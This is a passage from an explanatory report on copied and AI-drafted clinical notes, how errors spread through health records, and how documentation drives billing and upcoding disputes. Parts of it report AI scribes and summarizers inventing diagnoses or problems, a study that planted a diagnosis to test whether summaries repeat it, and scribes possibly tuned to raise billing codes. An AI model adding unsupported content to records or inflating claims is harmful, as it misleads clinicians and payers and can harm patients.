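### Copy-paste, copy-forward and cloned notes

Copy-paste duplicates a passage, such as a test result or a paragraph of history, elsewhere. Copy-forward reuses an earlier note, or part of it, as the start of a new one, which the clinician should then update. A cloned note is so similar to an earlier note, or to other patients' notes, that it may not describe the visit it is dated for, which makes payers suspicious. Cloned notes usually come from copying, but a template applied to 40 patients can also produce 40 nearly identical notes.

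Some copying is sensible. A list of past operations rarely changes between visits, and retyping it can introduce mistakes. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and students at an academic medical center in 2023. Some valued copying for material such as radiology reports, where the exact wording matters. One called copy-forward "the backbone of all (in-)patient charting". Many described the tools as a "necessary evil", and all the interviewees said that copying can put errors into notes.

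Whether a copied sentence is legitimate depends mostly on whether anyone checked it. Hirschtick (2012), in *Sloppy and Paste*, gives the example of a doctor who reuses a medical history and adds a dated line saying they reviewed it with the patient that day. PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a commentary on a US government patient safety site, accepts copying an examination forward when a patient is stable, provided the doctor reviews the text before signing. It adds that reviewing pasted text may take longer than writing the current findings, which gives a busy doctor a reason to skip the review.

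### How much text clinicians copy

The largest study of copying, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022), covers the years just before AI scribes. It examined 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Pennsylvania health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 through 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1 percent of the 33 billion words were duplicates. Of the duplicated text, 45.9 percent matched a note by a different author, though shared templates may account for some of that.

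The duplicated share rose from 33.0 percent for notes written in 2015 to 54.2 percent in 2020. Part of the rise may be an artifact, because the collection began in January 2015 and a sentence copied from a 2014 note would have looked new. But *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* also found an increase with a different method, which compared each note only with the last one the same clinician had written about the patient. Between 2009 and 2018, the median share of repeated text rose from 47.9 to 58.8 percent and the median note grew 60.1 percent longer, according to Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*.

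Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used tools in their electronic health record to trace how text got into notes, which comparing notes for matching text cannot show. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017) covers 23,630 notes by medical students, residents and hospital physicians from eight months of 2016. According to the American Medical Association's *Copy, paste, repeat*, the writers had typed only 18 percent of the text in a typical note and copied 46 percent, while the other 36 percent came from sources such as laboratory results and templates.

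Most duplicated text is probably harmless, since much of it is still true. In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, Payne (2021) tried to measure how much of it is risky, using hospital notes written in Seattle in 2016 and 2017. The median note was 66 percent similar to the previous day's note on the same patient. A physician examined pairs of consecutive notes with the repeated text highlighted and found that copying carried minimal or some risk in 23 of 88 pairs (26 percent). In a second set of reviews, the figure was 5 of 29 (17 percent). Neither set found a major risk.

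One note in Payne's sample stated that surgeons would operate "today" when they had operated the day before. Another still contained "will obtain MRI" after the MRI was finished and its results appeared elsewhere in the note. A colleague could resolve either mistake by reading a little further. But the reviewers saw only two days of each patient's notes, so they could not have noticed an error that took years to cause trouble.

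Newer measurements do not show whether copying has increased or decreased since AI scribes arrived. Cahoon and colleagues removed template text and all but the first instance of each copied passage from the complete charts of 1,000 Stanford patients, which shrank the charts by 47.3 percent. That figure combines templates with copying, and the charts include notes from years before anyone there used an AI scribe. *CARE* (2026), a study of AI-written medical summaries, found that 19.9 percent of the sentences in its source notes nearly matched an earlier sentence from the same hospital stay. At least one repeat appeared in 484 of 500 stays. The 19.9 percent rate is well below Penn's, but it is based on whole sentences within a single stay, while Penn's is based on ten-word runs across six years.

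### Routes from one note to the rest of the record

Fox and colleagues found a draft note with an invented aspirin allergy. If a doctor had signed it, the allergy could have spread in several ways. The next doctor might copy the history forward. A nurse might add aspirin to the allergy list, which the EHR checks when someone orders a drug. A referral letter might take the allergy to a hospital with its own records, where a clerk would enter it again. If the patient later stayed in that hospital, the discharge summary might list the allergy, and the family doctor would get the mistake back as information from the hospital. An AI chart summary could then restate the allergy in new words, with no sign of where it came from.

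Hirschtick describes a real error that spread about as far without AI. A doctor had written "PE" in a patient's record, meaning "physical examination". Somebody probably pasted the letters under past medical history, where "PE" means pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Later notes repeated the false diagnosis for nearly a decade, and it also appeared on the problem list, the EHR's running list of a patient's diagnoses. When the patient, by then 78, came to an emergency department with chest pain, the doctor saw the supposed clot in his history and ordered a CT scan to look for another. The patient told the doctor that he had never had a clot in his lungs.

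Even an impossible entry can stay in a patient's record for years. In one PSNet case, a man's problem list included the cesarean section and hysterectomy of his wife, a patient at the same clinic. The mistake was found only because he asked for his records when he was moving to another state, and a doctor new to the practice looked through them first. A false entry for high blood pressure would have been much harder to spot.

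Errors can also reach documents that prompt other people to act. *Beware of silent mistakes of ambient scribes*, in Alberta Doctors' Digest, gives the example of a patient whose right knee hurts. The scribe writes "left", and the mistake carries over into an X-ray request and then a surgical referral. The X-ray technician and the surgeon's office were not at the visit and have no other account of it.

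Copying can also make a true statement false, because the patient's condition may change after it was first written. PSNet's second case concerns a man in the hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, his doctors' notes contained identical examinations, filled in from earlier notes, that included the words "moves all extremities". On day 9, a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs and that the team was aware. An MRI showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord only on day 13. Six months later he was still almost completely paralyzed below the neck. The copied line may not have caused the delay, since it is unclear whether the nurse's warning reached the right doctors. But anyone who read only the doctors' notes would have thought somebody had seen him move his legs every day.

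In a malpractice case described in CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk*, a podiatrist put an 85-year-old woman with diabetes and nerve damage in a wedge-shaped boot to take pressure off a blistered toe. The podiatrist had relied on a copied note stating that she walked regularly, but she was becoming unsteady on her feet.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested whether AI summaries pass on doubtful statements, using hospital records that predate AI drafting. One model rewrote a passage in a patient's notes and added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as an open possibility. A second model then read all the notes and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. As a control, it also summarized a version of the notes with the same rewritten passage but without the added diagnosis.

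The planted diagnosis appeared in 24.6 percent of the summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 percent when it was not. Rates for five other summarizing models ranged from 2.5 to 31.2 percent. The summaries that included the diagnosis nearly always still described it as a possibility rather than a fact. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem, because one extra line barely changes the score of a long document.

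A physician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported, so the researchers' method of choosing them was imperfect. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the physician thought five of these would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

### A wrong invitation to diabetic screening

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-20s in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his records with him. Nolan (2025) reviewed the records for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The false diagnosis came from a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI".

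The summary dated from around the time the man went to the hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention the tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to probable heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. It also gave an address for a "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Annie, made by Anima Health, helps British general practices process incoming documents. In this case it was summarizing a document rather than a recorded visit, so it was not acting as an AI scribe. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said the staff member who reviewed the summary had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He also said that Anima's software only suggests codes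 and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it.

Anima did not answer Fortune's questions. Five weeks before the story, Anima's *Full Compliance with NHS England AVT Requirements* (2025) had described a different product, the company's voice recorder, as safe and fully compliant with NHS rules. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

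The two NHS accounts are compatible. The software created the false history, and a person trying to remove it saved the wrong file. Nolan presumes without proof that the summary led to the invitation, though no other source for the diabetes diagnosis has come to light. The invitation letter would not have mentioned the fictional hospital. The nurse may have questioned the diagnosis partly because the man was young and healthy, and might not have questioned the same entry for an overweight 60-year-old.

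### Why copies are not corroboration

A doctor who finds the same diagnosis in three notes will reasonably trust it more than a diagnosis in one. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the three writers each reached the diagnosis independently.

Suppose that 2 percent of patients like Hirschtick's have had a pulmonary embolism. Of 1,000 such patients, 20 have had one and 980 have not. Suppose also that doctors are ten times as likely to list an embolism in a note if the patient had one. For instance, they might list it for half of the 20 patients and mistakenly for 5 percent of the 980. That makes 10 true entries and 49 false ones, so about 17 percent of the entries are correct.

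Each further note from a doctor who checked independently multiplies the odds that the statement is true by ten. The odds rise from 10:49 after one note to 100:49 after two and 1,000:49 after three, which is a probability of about 95 percent. A copied note leaves the odds unchanged, because the second doctor would have pasted the same words whether they were true or false, so the probability is still 17 percent after three notes if the later two are copies of the first.

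Many real notes fall between these extremes. Suppose each later doctor copies the history but has a 50 percent chance of asking the patient about a given entry, and always deletes a false entry after asking. A false entry then has a 50 percent chance of surviving each visit, while a true one always survives, so each later note that repeats the entry doubles the odds that it is true.

| Notes listing the embolism | All written independently | Later notes copied unchecked | Later notes copied, half of them checked |
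|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | 29% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 45% |

A reader who cannot see the copying may treat a 17 percent chance as a 95 percent one. This mistake is easier to make when the notes have different signatures, and at Penn nearly half of the duplicated text matched a note by someone else. A dated line saying that the doctor reviewed the history with the patient, as in Hirschtick's example, would show the next reader that the entry had been checked again, provided the line is true and doctors don't copy it forward too.

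Agreement within a single document can mislead in the same way. The diagnosis of diabetes, the drugs and the doses all came from the one false London summary, though they might look like several pieces of evidence that fit together.

### Correcting the record

Clinicians normally fix a mistake in a signed note by attaching a dated correction, called an addendum. They leave the original wording in place because the note has to remain available as signed. This preserves the note's authenticity, but any copy made before the addendum still has the old wording and no correction.

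HIPAA's privacy rule also gives American patients the right to request an amendment to their records, and the provider generally has 60 days to respond. The provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, or in most cases if another provider created the record. A patient who disagrees with a refusal can add a written statement. If the provider agrees to the change, it must identify the affected records and attach or link the correction. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform people the patient names and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's harm.

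The rule therefore anticipates that errors spread, but it depends on someone knowing where they went. In Payne's study, staff opened a sample of hospital notes an average of 16.1 times each, and an addendum does not reach those who read the note before it was added and never reopen it. Cockburn (2026) reported for ABC News in Australia that an AI scribe at a urology appointment falsely recorded that the patient, Rebecca Green, had taken psychedelic mushrooms. Someone in Green's position can ask the urologist to correct the note, but may have no easy way to find out which letters and summaries already repeat the error.

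Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copied errors can become "impossible to correct", because there are too many copies and no way to mark the information as wrong. That may be too pessimistic for copies inside one hospital. Cahoon and colleagues point out that, since at least 2012, many hospital databases have logged which earlier notes a clinician copied from. A hospital could use these logs to look for notes containing text from a faulty one. But the logs do not record which passage the clinician copied, so somebody would have to compare the texts. The logs also would not cover anything a doctor retyped or sent to another hospital.

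Even when a correction reaches the right record, copies of the error may outnumber it. After the scare over the CT scan, staff updated the 78-year-old's record to state that he had never had a pulmonary embolism. Hirschtick worried that later doctors would miss the correction, because the record contained many confirmations of the embolism and only one refutation. Continuing the earlier calculation, suppose the correction is 20 times as likely to appear if the patient never had an embolism as if he had. A reader who knows that the three earlier entries are copies should lower the probability of a past embolism from 17 percent to about 1 percent. A reader who takes them for independent findings would lower it from 95 percent to about 50 percent, and might order the scan again.

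### Whether AI drafting reduces copying

An AI scribe that works only from the recording has no earlier note to copy, and it gives a busy doctor a quick alternative to copying an old one. In December 2025, Corby and colleagues wrote that no study had yet measured how scribes affect copying.

In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments in one American health system between May 2024 and June 2025. Clinicians had written 26,583 of these notes with an AI scribe. After adjustment for differences between patients, 9.4 percent of the AI-assisted notes contained text copied forward from earlier documentation, compared with 18.3 percent of the others (a difference of 8.9 percentage points, 95 percent confidence interval 6.2 to 11.6).

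This is good evidence that scribes can replace copying, but the clinicians chose when to use the scribe and may have used it mainly for visits with a long conversation and little history to bring forward. The measure also records only whether a note contained any copied text, so a note with one pasted line counts the same as one that is mostly copied. Kashiouris and colleagues did not check the notes for accuracy. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note, so the drafts replaced some of the clinicians' own writing as well as pasted text.

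Emergency departments are also an unusual place to study copying. Clinicians there mostly see new patients, and Corby and colleagues' interviewees said that people in such jobs tend not to copy. Copying is more common in daily notes on hospital wards, where the same team describes the same patient every morning. An AI scribe could make a larger difference there, or doctors might keep copying yesterday's plan and add the AI draft to it.

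A newly drafted note can still repeat an old error if the error comes up in conversation. A doctor who has just read a chart that wrongly lists a clot might say, "You had a clot in your lungs a few years ago." If the patient doesn't object, the scribe may record the clot as part of the history. The new note would share few words with the old one, and the EHR's copy log would show no link between them.

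Drafting tools that read the chart as well as the recording can repeat the chart's errors more directly. In another part of their study, Liu and colleagues added text to the records of 300 hospital stays and had a model summarize each record. They added AI summaries of earlier notes to some records and passages copied from human-written notes to others. When the added text made up half of the record, summaries of the records with AI text scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than summaries of the records with copied passages. The copied passages did little damage to the summaries.

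The later summaries got worse because of what the AI summaries contained, not how they were worded, since a model could rephrase copied notes without causing the same decline. The effect was modest, about half as large as the ordinary variation between repeated summaries of the same record, but a related measure of similarity to the physician's own summary fell for all seven models tested. Liu and colleagues added all the AI text at once, so their results do not show what happens when each summary becomes source material for the next over a period of months.

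AI can also produce the same sentences for different patients, as templates do. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found that a model repeated text across patients without copying it from any of their records. This happened often in items such as medications, risks and recommendations, but rarely in summaries. The corpus consisted of information extracted from patient records, so it is only indirect evidence about AI scribes. If scribes behave similarly, their account of a visit would usually be specific to the patient, but the advice at the end might be nearly the same for everyone.

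These possibilities make AI's effect on copying hard to measure with existing methods. Steinkamp and colleagues could detect only exact repetition and noted that they had probably missed paraphrased duplicates. If models increasingly reword old notes that doctors used to paste, a ten-word matching test would show less copying even while the same false diagnosis passed from one note to the next.

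## The note as proof of what was billed

A claim for an office visit includes codes for the visit and the diagnoses, but usually not the note. Most insurers pay based on the codes and ask for the note only if they audit the claim. The auditor then has to judge from the note, which software may have drafted, whether the visit was as complex as the doctor billed.

### What the note has to prove

Medicare pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary to diagnose or treat an illness or injury, a requirement called medical necessity. Doctors record the reasons for care in the note, so an auditor reviewing a bill for a spine scan expects to find symptoms there that would lead a doctor to order one. A long note is not enough to justify a higher charge. Three pages about a mild cold, for example, cannot justify the price of a complicated visit.

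The note also supports the level of the visit, which sets the price. Until 2021, the level of an office visit depended partly on how much history and examination the note documented, so a template that filled in a normal examination of many body systems could raise the bill. The rules now base the level on either the doctor's decision-making or the total time, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health care data company Trilliant Health. Emergency departments kept the old rules until 2023, so when Berdahl and colleagues watched emergency physicians between 2016 and 2018, documenting an examination that never happened could still raise the bill.

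Diagnoses affect payment in other ways. Medicare generally pays a hospital a set amount for each stay based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), and a secondary diagnosis such as anemia can move the stay into a higher-paying group. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide Medicare coverage, the government pays an insurer more for members whose diagnoses predict expensive care. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that doctors gain from those extra diagnoses only if their contract with the insurer gives them a share of the money. A false diabetes diagnosis, like one that a physician caught in the California pilot, could raise the government's payments to the insurer for all of the following year, even if the visit itself cost no more.

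### One office visit, level by level

Suppose the invented arthritis patient comes back for a routine check. The codes for returning patients run from 99211 to 99215, and the last digit is the level. To bill a given level by decision-making, the doctor must meet that level on at least two of three measures: the problems addressed, the information ordered or reviewed, and the risk of the treatment.

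Her arthritis is a single stable long-term illness, which counts as low. The doctor orders two blood tests, which also count as low. Continuing methotrexate, a prescription drug, makes the risk at least moderate. Only one measure is above low, so this is a level 3 visit. Billing by time also gives level 3, which requires at least 20 minutes, while level 4 requires at least 30. The time includes everything the doctor personally did for the patient that day, which took 22 minutes.

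| False statement in the note | Effect under the rules | Level it would support |
|---|---|---|
| "No swelling in the wrists," though nobody examined them | None | 3 |
| "High blood pressure, stable, continue tablets," though the doctor never dealt with it | Two stable illnesses make the problems moderate | 4 |
| "Reviewed discharge letter from hospital," though the doctor had not | A third item makes the information moderate | 4 |
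| "Total time 32 minutes" | Passes the 30-minute threshold | 4 |
| "Arthritis flaring, wrists swollen," though she is well | A worsening illness makes the problems moderate | 4 |

The invented normal examination could mislead the next doctor or a court, but it does not change the amount billed. An invented abnormal finding might, because it can make a stable illness look as if it is getting worse.

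The blood pressure entry is the hardest to judge. The patient may have high blood pressure and may have mentioned it, so a reviewer searching the transcript would find support for the diagnosis. But a problem counts toward the billing level only if the doctor addressed it at that visit. A scribe can also turn small talk into a medical problem. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a guide from the university's compliance office, gives the example of a patient who says, "We've been exhausted with the kids lately," and a draft that reports fatigue and increased stress at home.

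Errors can also lower a bill. If the doctor had treated her blood pressure and the draft left out that treatment, the note would support only level 3 for a level 4 visit. Omissions are common in AI drafts, so error rates alone are not evidence that scribes raise bills.

Trilliant Health argues that AI scribes almost certainly confirm the length of a visit more accurately than older methods. A recording measures how long the conversation lasted, but when billing by time, the doctor may also count time spent reading the chart beforehand or writing the note afterward, which the scribe does not hear. A scribe that saves ten minutes of writing should also reduce the time a doctor can honestly bill.

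The difference in payment between neighboring billing codes is small for any one visit. Trilliant Health uses $10 to $40 as an example, which would add up to millions of dollars across many clinics.

### Notes that look alike

Medicare contractors, the private companies that process and audit Medicare claims, have warned doctors for years about cloned notes. They may refuse to pay for a service supported only by such a note, because it does not show why this patient needed this service on this day. A contractor can refuse payment on these grounds without showing that the note is false. A stable patient can have the same true findings in March and June, but a June note that repeats the March note gives an auditor little reason to believe that anyone examined the patient again.

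The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services raised the same concern in two reports, in December 2013 and January 2014. He warned that copy-paste and excessive documentation in electronic records could make fraud easier, and found that Medicare's contractors had done little to adapt their reviews. Contractors could hardly refuse every note with repeated text, because half of the words in Penn Medicine's notes were duplicates.

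Similarity between notes is a weaker warning sign when an AI scribe drafts them. A draft made from a recording has fresh wording and details of the patient's life, even if it describes an examination that never happened. UTHealth Houston still expects auditors to look for notes with identical structures, signatures added very soon after the draft, and billing levels that do not match how sick the patient is. It describes AI scribes as essentially invisible to payers, who care whether the note reflects what happened.

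### When a false note leads to a false claim

The False Claims Act, the main federal law against overbilling government programs, covers bills to Medicare and Medicaid but not to commercial insurers. The government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, has to show that a claim was false, that the defendant knew this, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. A defendant who loses can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim.

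A note can be false without making the claim false. If the arthritis patient's doctor bills a level 3 visit and the note contains an invented wrist examination, the government still pays the right price. The invented blood pressure check, however, makes a level 3 visit look like level 4, so the government pays more. The Supreme Court called the materiality standard "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), so a government lawyer would rather build a case on the blood pressure check than on the wrist examination. An invented examination could still be material to other claims, for instance if it was used to justify an expensive scan.

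It is harder to prove that a doctor knew a claim was false if the doctor signed the draft note without reading it. The False Claims Act defines knowledge as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, or reckless disregard for it. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud, but it must show more than an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually knew and believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed.

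A doctor who signs one draft unread at the end of a long day and misses the blood pressure entry was probably just careless. The case for recklessness is much stronger if the doctor has already deleted several such entries, knows that the scribe adds problems nobody discussed, and keeps signing unread drafts at the billing level the software suggests. Deliberate ignorance would fit a doctor who suspects the drafts are inflating the bills and therefore avoids reading them.

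The audit trail would help separate these cases. Two hundred long notes, each signed a few seconds after the doctor first opened it, would be strong evidence of a habit of signing without reading. An unedited note is weaker evidence, since some drafts need no changes. Many clinics add a line saying the doctor has reviewed the note and verified its accuracy. A doctor who has not read the note knows this line is untrue, though the government would still have to connect it to a false claim for payment.

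Managers can have the necessary knowledge too. A clinic whose own audit finds that its scribe regularly adds untreated problems to notes can no longer say it was unaware. Medicare's rules also require providers to return any overpayment they identify, generally within 60 days, and knowingly keeping the money can itself violate the Act.

### The Vohra settlement

In a case involving Vohra Wound Physicians that ended in November 2025, the government blamed the company's software for false records. Vohra treats wounds at the bedside in nursing homes. Its doctors often performed debridement, the removal of dead or unhealthy tissue. Medicare pays more for surgical debridement than for nonsurgical debridement.

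In *United States Files False Claims Act Complaint Against Vohra Wound Physicians Management* (April 2025), the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Vohra programmed its own record software to bill debridements as surgical even when they were not. The software also allegedly added Modifier 25 automatically. Doctors use that code to bill Medicare for a significant, separate examination done on the same day as a procedure, in addition to the procedure itself. The complaint also alleges that Vohra set debridement targets based on revenue and pressed its doctors to meet them.

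RACmonitor's *DOJ Reaches $45 Million False Claims Act Settlement* describes software with built-in templates that allegedly filled in clinical documentation to match the bill, making it look as if surgery had taken place. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and HHS cracking down on alleged wound care fraud* (2026) adds that the software allegedly restricted doctors' clinical decisions, and that the government sued without a whistleblower.

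Vohra and its owner agreed to pay $45 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*. They also accepted five years of oversight, including an independent review of the company's claims and health information technology. The settlement resolved allegations without a court finding of liability, so it sets no precedent on templated notes.

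The software in the Vohra case followed fixed rules and was not an AI scribe. But the government's theory was that the people who allegedly designed the system to overbill knew what it was doing, so the case did not depend on what each doctor noticed before signing. A company could face a similar accusation if it deliberately tuned an AI scribe to find higher codes regardless of what happened at the visit. The accusation would be harder to prove if the model overstated visits by accident, at least until someone at the company learned of the problem. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) warns physicians that lawyers and auditors are starting to read AI-drafted notes closely.

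### Billing since AI scribes arrived

The best-designed study of billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.2 million visits with 1,565 UCSF physicians between January 2023 and April 2025, a period in which 698 of the physicians adopted one of two commercial scribes. They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change over the same weeks among physicians who had not adopted a scribe, which removes trends that affected everyone.

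Medicare uses relative value units (RVUs) to price physicians' services. Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit than expected (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and 1.81 more per week (0.86 to 2.75). They also saw 0.80 more patients per week (0.05 to 1.56). At Medicare's 2025 rates, the weekly increase in RVUs is worth $3,044 per physician per year.

UCSF gives these weekly changes as 5.8 percent more RVUs and 2.8 percent more visits. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients, not from how doctors coded each visit. The rest is small but could reflect a real change in coding. If it came entirely from visits moving from level 3 to level 4, roughly one visit in 15 to one in 30 would have moved, depending on whether the RVUs include the practice's costs or only the physician's work.

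The physicians chose whether to adopt a scribe and when to use it, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways that also changed over time. Holmgren and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the increase reflects more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the visit justified). A private gift to UCSF's program for monitoring clinical AI paid for part of the study.

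Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other physicians' claims. UCSF takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards, but insurers could not have judged notes they never asked for. The study also ended before some large insurers began cutting high-level claims automatically.

Scribe vendors report larger effects. Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 11 percent more work RVUs and 14 percent more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit, according to figures that Dai and colleagues took from the website of Abridge, its scribe vendor. Work RVUs can rise because doctors see more patients, so the 14 percent increase is more relevant to coding. But that increase could come from diagnoses that doctors used to leave out or from ones that did not belong in the note.

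Another health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, according to a Peterson Health Technology Institute study reported in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). That is about four times the UCSF estimate. Systems with large gains have more reason to publicize them, which may account for part of the difference.

Trilliant Health examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose at every system, by 7.4 to 11.8 percentage points. For new patients, the share rose by 13.5 to 19.5 points, reaching 80 percent at one system.

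These figures are weak evidence about the effect of scribes. The period begins about five years before most clinics had a scribe, and the 2021 rule change falls in the middle of it. Trilliant had no comparison group of systems without scribes. Its earlier analysis found that, across physicians' offices in general, level 4 visits rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits by returning patients between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase might have happened without scribes.

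### The insurers' estimates

The largest sums come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers that would benefit if hospitals billed less. Its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates that about $663 million spent on hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion on outpatient care "may be tied" to aggressive coding with AI. Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study* describes both figures as national projections.

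The accompanying paper, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), used commercial claims for hospital stays from April 2022 through March 2025 to measure how often hospitals coded a stay as complex. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the rest. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers chose the first group for its growth.

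They then looked for diagnoses that had become more common without a matching increase in treatment. Their main example is anemia caused by bleeding after childbirth. At hospitals where this code increased most, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity stays, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. At the other hospitals the code barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.2 percent.

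The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, and about half of their increase only brought them up to the others' level. That could mean they had been missing real cases. The rest of the increase is harder to explain as catching up. Transfusions are also an imperfect check, because doctors can treat milder anemia with iron.

One insurer had an obstetrician help audit maternity charts at a hospital system where the code had jumped from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of admissions in two years. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established criteria for the diagnosis. This is the most direct evidence of overstated bills in any of these studies, but the insurer did the audit itself, and the result cannot be applied to hospitals in general because the insurer picked one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

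The link to AI is even weaker. Digital Health Insights notes that the research does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. Another summary, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, cites one facility whose complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent elsewhere in its state. A single facility's rating could have risen for many reasons. Even if AI was responsible, it might have been coding software that searches the whole chart for billable diagnoses, not a scribe that listens to visits.

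A newer analysis by the association put the extra cost to its member plans at $942 million over two years. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that "there may be an element of correct coding there" but considered upcoding with the help of technology more likely.

### Fuller notes, inflated notes or sicker patients

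Insurers and providers now largely agree that billing has become more intense. Axios reports that those in a Peterson institute working group shared this view, especially about 2025. The two sides disagree about why billing has intensified.

Vendors and many hospitals believe that AI scribes record work that doctors always did but were too busy to write down. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that doctors had probably been under-coding, perhaps because their notes were incomplete or because they feared the False Claims Act. This is plausible, since Weiner and colleagues found that ordinary notes omit true findings far more often than they include invented ones. HFMA (2026), the hospital finance association's news service, also reported an expert's argument that the insurers had mistaken better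 documentation for upcoding.

Trilliant Health also argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. But many clinics could buy similar software tuned to find billable detail and overstate their visits without anyone agreeing to cheat. Trilliant itself says that at least some vendors have undoubtedly promoted their products as a way to maximize payment.

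Insurers answer that if patients really were sicker, they should be getting more treatment. That test is reasonable for anemia severe enough to need a transfusion, but it works poorly for an office visit, where good care for a complicated patient may mean deciding to change nothing. According to Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), nearly 70 percent of actuaries at 27 health plans named AI documentation and coding among their top three cost pressures for 2027. These are the opinions of people who work for insurers, and labor, supplies and greater use of care still account for more of the expected increase in costs.

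The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, points to other causes: an aging population, more chronic disease, changes in the coding rules, and the move of simpler cases out of hospitals. It cites the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, which rose about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But that index is based on the same DRGs that extra diagnoses can raise, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Aging also doesn't explain why anemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and stayed flat at others.

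The association makes a fairer point about the insurers' own record, citing a 2025 estimate by Medicare's payment advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. That record is a reason to want someone other than an insurer to do the audits, though it does not show that hospitals code accurately.

### Automatic downcoding

In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code, according to Dai and colleagues. Billing specialists call this downcoding. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews.

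The American Hospital Association objects that insurers often cut the payment without reading the note, and that providers then have to appeal, often successfully. Suppose that 80 of 100 level 4 claims are accurate and 20 should have been level 3, which pays $40 less. Cutting all 100 to level 3 saves the insurer $800 it did not owe, but also withholds $3,200 it did owe. Appeals would correct some of this, but a small practice may decide that $40 is not worth the paperwork.

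Downcoding also gives doctors a reason to document every problem and test result in detail, in case an insurer challenges the bill, and an AI scribe makes this easy. Dai and colleagues foresee a cycle in which providers code more, insurers cut payment rates, and clinics that adopt scribes late get the lower rates without having had the extra income. They suggest that regulators require insurers to publish their downcoding criteria and allow appeals.

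### What a comparison with recordings would show

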